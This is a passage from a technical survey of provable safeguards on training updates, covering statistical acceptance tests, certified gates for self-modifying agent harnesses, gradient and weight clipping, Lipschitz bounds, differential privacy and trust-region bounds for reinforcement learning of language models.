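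A final check used 12,804 images that had played no part in these decisions. The accepted model scored 77.35%, up from 65.36%, and the refused one scored 77.39%. The refused model's lead had shrunk from 0.43 points on the development set to 0.04, as one would expect after picking the best of three on that set.

The run shows that the procedure can work, but both decisions were easy. A gain of 11.9 points would pass almost any test, and a fixed 5% level would also have rejected the second candidate. The guarantee concerns average accuracy on the pool of 50,000 images, from which both tests drew at random. If training adapted to that pool through many decisions, accuracy could improve there but not on new photographs.

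In a numerical experiment, Wu and colleagues counted false acceptances over 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. The program had to choose how finely a standard integration method divides the range of each of 36 test integrals. Its score was the share of integrals it computed to within 0.001. The count was exact because they knew the true score of every setting. In each run, eight comparisons screened each proposal before a longer test.

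| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Fixed 5% level per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The budget prevented the errors that screening allowed, but it raised the final score by less than 2 points and needed about nine times as many comparisons. The fixed level did just as well with fewer comparisons. When the integrals had to be accurate to within 0.0001, screening alone made no errors, and all three tests reached the same final score.

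In further simulations with artificial updates, false acceptances occurred in at most 0.2% of runs with the budget and in 3% to 4% with the fixed level. Nearly all of the falsely accepted updates had no effect rather than a harmful one. The budget also blocked useful updates. In one setting, where the largest possible gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for the fixed level. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid harm may therefore gain little from a rule that also counts harmless updates as errors.

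### How much evidence a small gain needs

For a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, Wu and colleagues give the number of comparisons that ensures that a real gain $\mu$ passes with probability at least $1-\beta$:

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\Bigl(\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\Bigr)^2.$$

Suppose the budget is $\delta=0.05$, and the tenth candidate is truly better by 1 percentage point, so $\mu=0.01$. Its error level is $0.05/110$, and $\log(1/\alpha_{10})=\log 2200\approx7.70$. For a 90% chance of acceptance, $\log(1/\beta)=\log10\approx2.30$. The square roots of these two logarithms add up to about 4.29, and squaring that sum gives about 18.4. Multiplying by $2/\mu^2=20{,}000$ gives about 368,000 pairs of scores.

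Each pair requires two evaluations, one for each model. A training step on a minibatch of 128 takes about as much computation as 384 evaluations, so this one test takes about as much as 1,900 training steps. That might be practical for a few important checkpoints, but not for each update. A much smaller test, with Or's 16 examples and a 5% level, would pass only if the measured gain exceeded 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

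The number of pairs needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the number of earlier attempts. The first attempt would need about 236,000 pairs and the hundredth about 503,000, but a 10-point gain at the tenth attempt would need only about 3,700.

A better test can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two models' scores differ as much as possible on every example. In the second ImageNet-100 test, the models differed in correctness on only 3.2% of the draws. At that rate of disagreement and with a true gain of 1 point, a normal approximation suggests that about 7,000 pairs would be enough at the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test benefits from the low rate of disagreement because it counts only the examples on which exactly one model is right.

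### Why acceptances eventually stop

With a finite error budget and a fixed limit on the evidence per attempt, a run can accept only finitely many updates. Suppose each test sees at most ten results, each a win or a loss for the candidate. The strongest possible evidence is ten wins, which a candidate of equal strength achieves with probability $1/1024$. Once $\alpha_k$, the error allowed at attempt $k$, is below $1/1024$, even ten wins are too weak to justify acceptance. With $\alpha_k=0.05/(k(k+1))$, a test without added randomness cannot accept any candidate from the seventh attempt on, however good.

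Wu and colleagues prove a general version. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the evidence at some attempt and $Q$ its distribution if the candidate were exactly as good as the current model. Assume that no possible outcome is more than $C$ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$, with the same $C$ for every attempt. Let $A$ be the set of outcomes that lead to acceptance. If the test accepts an equal candidate with probability at most $\alpha_k$, then

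$$P(A)\le C\,Q(A)\le C\alpha_k.$$

The expected number of acceptances over all attempts is at most $C\delta$. This bound is finite, so the probability of infinitely many acceptances is zero.

When each attempt gives $N$ wins or losses, $C$ is at most $2^N$. With ten results per attempt and $\delta=0.05$, the bound allows 51 acceptances on average, while by the argument above the run stops after six. With 512 results, the bound exceeds $10^{152}$ and has no practical meaning. Wu and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't give a step at which acceptances stop.

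The limit on evidence is essential, and removing it need not take much computation. The number of pairs in the sample-size formula grows only with $\log(1/\alpha_k)$, so a program can keep detecting gains of the same size by slowly enlarging its samples. The more serious obstacle is that gains usually shrink as a model improves, and halving the gain quadruples the required number of pairs.

With a fixed sample, the chance of acceptance can fall long before the theoretical end. For a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 win-or-loss results, Wu and colleagues' betting test accepts with probability 29% at a 5% level, but only 4.6% at the tenth attempt, where the budget sets a stricter level. No test could exceed 14.6% at that stricter level, so the drop comes partly from their choice of test and partly from the level itself.

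### Agents that modify themselves

Two papers from 2026 extend these ideas to *agents*, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The updates leave the model's weights fixed and change its *harness*, which consists of the prompts, tools and code around it.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds directly on Wu and colleagues' method. It sets the error levels to

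$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{3.39\,k\,\log^2(k+1)},$$

where the constant makes them add up to $\delta$. These levels fall more slowly than $\delta/(k(k+1))$, so late candidates face a less strict test. The advantage is small, because sample sizes depend on the logarithm of the level. For a 90% chance of acceptance at the thousandth attempt, the slower schedule reduces the required sample by only about 8%.

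An agent's updates can also change the data it later encounters. Sengupta therefore lowers the estimated gain according to how much an edit changes the distribution of scores. This correction depends on a constant that nobody can reliably estimate during the run, and Sengupta does not prove that the whole loop is safe. The gate's tolerance also allows edits whose estimated lower limit is slightly negative. Wu and colleagues note that small losses can then accumulate, as they do in bio-creep.

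Sengupta's experiments show how misleading a single measurement can be. In one run on 52 software repair tasks, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent had the same configuration as the control. It solved 36 tasks, while the control solved 29. The full system, which did not include this gate, solved 34. Its reported gain of 5 tasks over the control is smaller than the difference of 7 between two runs of the same configuration.

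Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, also guarantee the size of the improvement. Their rule estimates how much a candidate gains on tasks where the current agent tends to fail and how much its performance changes on tasks where the agent tends to succeed. After allowing for sampling error, it calculates a lower limit $\Delta_k$ on the overall gain, and accepts only if this limit is positive. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

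$$J_K-J_0\ \ge\sum_{\text{accepted }k}\Delta_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the agent's average score on users' tasks after $k$ steps. For example, five accepted updates with $\Delta_k=0.02$ guarantee a total gain of 0.1.

Because scores can't exceed 1, the same inequality limits the number of updates. An agent that starts at 0.6 can accept at most 20 updates that each guarantee a gain of 0.02. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any candidate will pass. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which the agent never proposes another useful change after a successful first update.

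The rule can also stop accepting updates while the agent can still improve, because it counts the largest permitted change on successful tasks entirely as a loss. With a failure rate of 10% and a permitted average change of 0.05, it can't approve any update once the average score reaches 0.955, even with exact measurements. Another rule from Cai and colleagues avoids this ceiling by estimating each candidate's own losses. The remaining gains still become harder to verify as they shrink. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the current score and 1.

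In one experiment, an agent for data science problems produced 288 outputs, each meant to be a change to its harness. On separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet the required gain without changing too much else. The acceptance rule, which had only 48 tasks for each decision, approved two. It refused one candidate whose estimated gain on failed tasks was 0.146 because the lower limit of that estimate was 0.038, below the required 0.05. Later runs supported a real overall gain of at least 0.056 on the separate tasks, so the rule had refused an improvement because it had too little evidence.

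### When the data shift

All these guarantees compare models on a particular distribution of examples. If that distribution changes, a model can get worse without any update. Cai and colleagues account for this by subtracting the total change from the guaranteed gain:

$$J_K-J_0\ \ge\sum_{\text{accepted }k}\Delta_k-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta_k.$$

Here each $J$ uses the task distribution at its own step, and $\eta_k$ is the *total variation distance* between the distributions at steps $k$ and $k+1$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks. Suppose five accepted updates guarantee a total gain of 0.1, but the distribution shifts by 0.005 at each of 40 steps. The shifts add up to 0.2, so the theorem allows the score to fall by up to 0.1. An engineer would also need a bound on the shifts, including any that the updates cause.

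A shift can also lead to wrong decisions, because past data may favour a model that will do worse in future. Feng and colleagues simulated models whose relative performance rose and fell in cycles. The policy that compared each proposal with all earlier approved models now made bad approvals and ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the unchanged initial model. The policy still worked when both models rose and fell together, which kept their order the same.

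Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, limits the average loss over time rather than controlling individual approvals. The method assumes a known limit on how much the data change from one period to the next. It combines the predictions of several approved models and adjusts their weights as new results arrive. It can also decline to predict, which incurs a fixed loss $c$ that could represent, for instance, the cost of referring a patient to a doctor. If the shifts stay within the assumed limit, the expected average loss is at most $c$ plus a chosen margin.

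The option to decline makes this bound possible. A system that always declined would have an average loss of exactly $c$, so the method only has to avoid doing much worse than that. The bound is useful when declining is safe and $c$ is small. An optimiser can similarly leave the weights unchanged. But if the data have shifted, the old weights may already have a high loss, and rejecting updates cannot limit that loss.

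## Limits built into each update: clipping, weight bounds, privacy and policy change

An acceptance rule has to measure the network after an update, and the measurement may be wrong. Some guarantees follow from the way the optimiser computes the update, so they need no such measurement. Their proofs are short and don't depend on whether training is going well.

### Clipped gradients

Gradient clipping at a threshold $c$ replaces each gradient $g$ with

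$$\mathrm{clip}(g)=g\cdot\min\Bigl(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\Bigr).$$

An SGD step with learning rate $\eta_t$ then has length at most $c\,\eta_t$. A path is at least as long as the straight line between its ends, so

$$\lVert w_T-w_0\rVert\le c\sum_{t<T}\eta_t.$$

With $c=1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the weights are at most 2.5 from where they started after 250 steps. This holds even if the data are corrupt or the gradients have the wrong sign.

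Clipping limits how far each update moves the weights but not how it changes the loss, so it can stop a run from diverging without making it converge. For example, gradient descent on $w^2$ with learning rate 1.1 diverges from $w=1$. With gradients clipped at 1, $w$ first moves to $-0.1$, swings more widely around 0 over the next nine steps, and then keeps alternating between about $-0.58$ and $0.52$.

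Clipping minibatch gradients can reverse the direction of training. The linear losses in the earlier counterexample to Adam had slopes of 3, $-1$ and $-1$. Clipping at 1 turns the 3 into a 1, which changes the average slope from ⅓ to $-⅓$, so SGD moves right until it reaches the point in the interval with the highest average loss.

The distance bound doesn't apply to Adam, because Adam's steps hardly change if clipping shortens every gradient by the same factor. Clipping still helps Adam when a single gradient is unusually large, since it limits that gradient's influence on the running averages.

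Adam does have a limit of its own, with or without clipping. For each weight, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac{|m_t|}{\sqrt{v_t}}\le\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}},$$

which is about 7.3 for $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. No weight can move by more than 7.3 times the learning rate in one step. But if a million weights all do so, the whole step is 7,300 times the learning rate. An engineer who wants the tighter bound can clip Adam's update instead of the gradient.

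### A ceiling on the weights

The distance bound grows as long as the run continues, whereas weight decay can give a permanent limit. Suppose each update has the form

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,(u_t-\lambda w_t),\qquad \lVert u_t\rVert\le1,\qquad \eta\lambda\le1,$$

where $u_t$ is the optimiser's proposal and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The new norm is at most $(1-\eta\lambda)\lVert w_t\rVert+\eta$. Subtracting $1/\lambda$ from both sides gives

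$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert-\frac1\lambda\le(1-\eta\lambda)\Bigl(\lVert w_t\rVert-\frac1\lambda\Bigr).$$

The norm therefore never exceeds the larger of its initial value and $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.001$, $1/\lambda$ is 10, and if the norm starts above 10, the excess at least halves about every 6,900 steps. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves this for every norm and every way of choosing $u_t$. If the proposals have norm at most $b$, $b/\lambda$ replaces $1/\lambda$ in the bound.

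Muon suits this result well because it sets every singular value of its proposal to 1, so the proposal's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, is 1. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes Sfyraki and Wang's geometric interpretation, in which each step moves the weights a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way towards a point on the surface of a ball of radius $1/\lambda$, so weights inside the ball can't leave it.

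The versions of Muon used in large runs have a higher ceiling. The report on *Kimi K2* (2025), an open language model with about a trillion weights, gives a rule that multiplies each proposal by $0.2\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the matrix's larger dimension. For $n=7{,}168$, the width of K2's main layers, the factor is about 17, so $\lambda=0.1$ would give a ceiling of about 170 instead of 10. *DeepSeek-V4* also combines rescaled Muon updates with weight decay, but trains its embeddings and output layer with AdamW.

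AdamW's limit of 7.3 per weight is a poor substitute because it allows a proposal for a 7,168 by 2,048 matrix to have a spectral norm of up to about 28,000. Actual proposals are usually much smaller, but the proof has to cover the largest one possible.

A ceiling can also exclude the best weights. If the loss is $(w-20)^2$, which is lowest at 20, and the weight decay is $\lambda=0.1$, an optimiser that starts at 0 and always proposes $+1$ approaches 10, where the loss is 100. Without decay there is no ceiling, and *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) found that the spectral norms of Muon's weight matrices then drift upwards, mainly because the rows grow longer. The paper's optimiser controls the row lengths separately, which avoided the drift and made the result less sensitive to $\lambda$.

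### Clipping attention scores

Limiting the size of two matrices separately can still let their product become very large. In a Transformer, each *attention head* computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. It then scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and dividing by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The score determines how much the first token draws on the second. When the Kimi team trained a 53-billion-weight model with Muon in a trial, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence.

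Their remedy, *QK-Clip*, acts after each update. If a head's largest score $S$ on the current batch exceeded a threshold $\tau$, it multiplies both the query weights and the key weights of that head by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. Every score is proportional to both sets of weights, so this multiplies the scores by $\tau/S$. With $\tau=100$ and $S=400$, it halves both sets of weights and divides the scores by four.

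This is a looser guarantee than the ceiling on the weights. The program measures $S$ before the update and rescales the weights after it, so the new scores can still be somewhat above 100. Another batch, or a change in an earlier layer, can also produce a higher score. K2's largest scores rose to 100 early on and stayed there, then settled at lower values after about 30% of training. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Nobody trained a second K2 without QK-Clip, so the run alone doesn't show how many spikes the clipping prevented.

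*DeepSeek-V4* instead normalises the queries and keys. If each has 128 components with an average square of 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits every score in every batch to $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11, before any learned rescaling. But its training runs still had the loss spikes that simple rollbacks couldn't fix, so large attention scores can't be the only cause of spikes.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

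Limiting the weights can limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes. A function has *Lipschitz bound* $K$ if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most $K$ times that distance. For multiplication by a matrix, the smallest such $K$ is the matrix's spectral norm. When one function feeds into another, their bounds multiply, so ten layers with a bound of 2 each have a combined bound of 1,024.

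Standard Transformers have no finite Lipschitz bound, because attention has none. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture so that it has one. They divided the attention scores by the dimension instead of its square root, removed the normalisation layers, and replaced the sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average. After each training step, they also shrank any weight matrix whose norm was too large. They prove that one of their methods always keeps the spectral norm below a chosen limit when used with Muon, because the size of Muon's update is known in advance and the program can calculate how much to shrink the large singular values.

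The table shows the results for language models with 145 million weights, where accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly on held-out text.

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (tuned baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline took four times as much data and a bound too large to be meaningful in practice, since it would allow an input change of $10^{-200}$ to alter the output by $10^{64}$.

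Results were better on smaller problems. On CIFAR-10 images, networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619 were both about 45% accurate, but the one with the smaller bound was harder to fool with small changes to the images. A small Transformer with a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in a Shakespeare text.

The weight limits helped even when the final bound was too large to be useful. On one large batch, the largest internal value was 160 in the network with bound $10^{264}$ and 148,480 in the baseline. The modified architecture diverged without the weight limits. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their bounds may be far above the networks' real sensitivity, but the exact value is computationally hard to find. Even a tight bound wouldn't show that a network had learned anything, because a network that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz bound of zero.

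### Limiting what the weights reveal

Clipping can also protect the people whose data a network learns from. Someone who obtains the trained weights might try to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. A training procedure $A$ is *$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private* if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible results,

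$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the result can reveal, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the record was included. With $\varepsilon=1.26$ and a negligible $\delta$, seeing the weights can raise this estimate to at most 78%.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced a version of SGD with this property, known as DP-SGD. At each step the program does the following:

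1. It draws a random group of examples, in which each example has a probability $q$ of being included.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the group and clips each one to length $c$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma c$ to every component.
4. It divides by the group size and takes an ordinary step.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most $c$, and the noise hides a change of that size. Take $c=1$ and look only along the direction of the change. The observer sees a number $o$ drawn from a normal distribution centred at 0 without the example and at 1 with it. If the example was absent, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

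$$\ell=\frac{1-2o}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This *privacy loss* measures how strongly $o$ supports the true explanation. It is normally distributed with mean $1/(2\sigma^2)$ and standard deviation $1/\sigma$. When $\sigma=4$, the mean is about 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so a single step reveals little. By symmetry, it has the same distribution if the example was present. If the privacy loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, the step is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private.

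Random sampling strengthens the protection because the observer doesn't know which groups contain a given example. With $q=0.01$, the example is absent from 99% of them. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) explains that sampling reduces the $\varepsilon$ of each step by a factor of order $q$.

The limit on each step holds whatever the earlier weights were, so the privacy losses of all the steps simply add up. Adding the worst cases would give a total proportional to the number of steps $T$. But large losses are rare and seldom coincide, and the total that matters grows only like $\sqrt T$. The *moments accountant* makes this precise. For each step it bounds $\alpha(k)=\log\mathbb E[e^{k\ell}]$ for several values of $k$, and it adds these bounds over the run. Markov's inequality then gives the probability that the total loss exceeds $\varepsilon$:

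$$\delta=\min_k\,e^{\alpha_{\text{total}}(k)-k\varepsilon}.$$

With $q=0.01$, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the accountant gives $\varepsilon=1.26$ after 10,000 steps and 2.55 after 40,000. The best earlier method gave 9.34 and 24.22 for the same runs. Since $e^{24.22}$ is about 33 billion, the earlier bound gave no meaningful privacy guarantee for the longer run.

The proof doesn't use the loss, so the privacy guarantee holds even if training diverges. Unlike the distance bound, it also holds if Adam replaces SGD, because Adam only processes gradients that already contain the noise, and further processing can't reveal more about the data. But an acceptance rule that tests updates on the private examples would reveal more, so it would need its own share of the privacy budget.

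The noise can be much larger than the average of the clipped gradients. Suppose a network has a million weights, the clipping threshold is 1, and the data set has 60,000 examples, so groups contain 600 on average. With $\sigma=4$, the noise in the averaged gradient has length about 6.7, while the average of the clipped gradients has length at most 1. The noise partly cancels over many steps, but the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD often lowers accuracy considerably, is very sensitive to its settings and can amplify existing biases.

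The protection also weakens when the data set repeats information. With ten copies of one record, the bound rises from 1.26 to 12.6, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 300,000.

### A bound on lost reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a network chooses actions and receives rewards. Its *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its *return* $J(\pi)$ is the expected sum of the rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. After an update, the new policy may reach states that the old one rarely visited, and data from the old policy give little information about them.

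Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, bounded the harm this can do. Let the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ be the extra return from choosing action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi$. The *surrogate* $L_\pi(\pi')$ estimates the new policy's return from these advantages, as if the new policy visited every state as often as the old one. Then

$$J(\pi')\ge L_\pi(\pi')-C\,D(\pi,\pi'),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

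where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest absolute advantage. $D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in the state where the policies differ most.

For the proof, let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. If both policies use the same random numbers, they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step. After $t$ steps they have therefore separated with probability at most $t\alpha$. In any one state, the new policy's average advantage is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$ in size, because the old policy's is zero. Ignoring the change in visited states thus causes an error of at most $2\cdot t\alpha\cdot2\alpha\varepsilon$ at step $t$. Summing with the discount gives

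$$4\varepsilon\alpha^2\sum_{t\ge0}t\gamma^t=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

and $\alpha^2$ is never larger than $D$.

If an algorithm always picks the policy $\pi'$ that maximizes the lower bound $L_\pi(\pi')-C\,D(\pi,\pi')$ on the return, the return can never fall. The bound equals $J(\pi)$ when the policy stays the same, so its maximum is at least $J(\pi)$. But an algorithm that never changes the policy would also satisfy this guarantee, and the proof assumes exact advantages, which in practice are noisy estimates.

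With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, $C$ is 39,600, so a policy change of $D=0.01$ permits a loss of 396. Pinsker's inequality, $\alpha^2\le D/2$, halves the permitted loss to 198, but this is still more than the whole range of returns, which is 0 to 100 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. Even with this tighter bound, limiting the loss to 1 would require a $D$ of about 0.00005.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm instead maximises the surrogate while limiting the average divergence, which avoids the tiny steps but gives up the proof that the return never falls. It usually improved the return anyway, on simulated robots and Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a worst-case limit for steps of this kind. It allows a fall of

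$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the limit on the average divergence and $\varepsilon'$ is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon'=1$, that is 1,400.

### Attempts at usable bounds for language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to fine-tune language models, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the trust-region bound. Each token is an action, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer. Without discounting, $\gamma=1$ and $C$ is infinite, so the bound has to use the answer's length, $T$ tokens, instead of the discount. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same proof then bounds the surrogate's error by $T(T-1)\,D$.

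For an answer of 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, this comes to 1,677, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate. They derive several tighter bounds. One uses the fact that KL divergences add up along an answer, so that the distance between the two policies' partial answers grows like $\sqrt t$ instead of $t$. This gives

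$$\tfrac43\,T^{3/2}D,$$

or 35 in the example. Another uses the divergence between complete answers. If that is only 0.01, the error is at most 8.2, and measuring total variation directly lowers it to 4.1.

A bound of 4.1 is four times the largest possible reward, although Li and colleagues call their guarantees non-vacuous. The bounds become useful for shorter answers or smaller policy changes. At 100 tokens, the $T^{3/2}$ bound is 0.13. Certifying a surrogate gain of 0.1 at 4,096 tokens with this bound would require a divergence below about 0.0000003 per token.

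Their algorithm discards every sampled answer in which the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. This doesn't enforce the bound, which requires the divergence to stay within the threshold in every context the model could reach. Li and colleagues point out that the algorithm discards nothing when this condition holds, and that the bound doesn't apply when it fails. A discarded answer still shows that the condition has failed, and discarding such answers removes some of the most harmful gradients. Their training runs on mathematics problems stayed stable with a threshold of 0.05, but that is 500 times the divergence in the worked example.

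The usual algorithm, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), uses the ratio between a sampled token's new and old probabilities instead of measuring the divergence. It stops rewarding a change once this ratio leaves a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio can be misleading. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, so PPO clips the change even though it moves less than 0.1% of the total probability. But PPO allows a common token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which moves 19% of the total. The paper's alternative method estimates the divergence itself, and it trained more stably and scored higher on a mathematics test.

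Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that uses an average instead of the worst case:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ge L'-4\xi\bar D,$$

where $L'$ is the surrogate gain, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the total variation distances over an answer's tokens. This bound can never certify an improvement. Each token contributes at most $2\xi$ times its distance to the surrogate, so $L'$ is at most $2\xi\bar D$ and the right-hand side is never positive. It can only limit the harm.

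*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits at the start of an answer, because a change to an early token affects everything after it. It also limits the accumulated change. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the whole answer as one action, so its constant depends only on the range of rewards. Length still matters through the divergence, since 4,096 tokens at 0.0001 each can add up to 0.41. The surrogate also becomes harder to estimate, because the probability ratio of an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If all 4,096 ratios are 1.01, the product is about $5\times10^{17}$.

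Limiting the harm an update can do is much easier than guaranteeing an improvement. In Li and colleagues' example, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of complete answers is 0.05. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward can't change by more than that distance, so the update can lower it by at most 0.05. This limit is useful for one update, but after 20 such updates the permitted losses add up to 1, the whole range of the reward.
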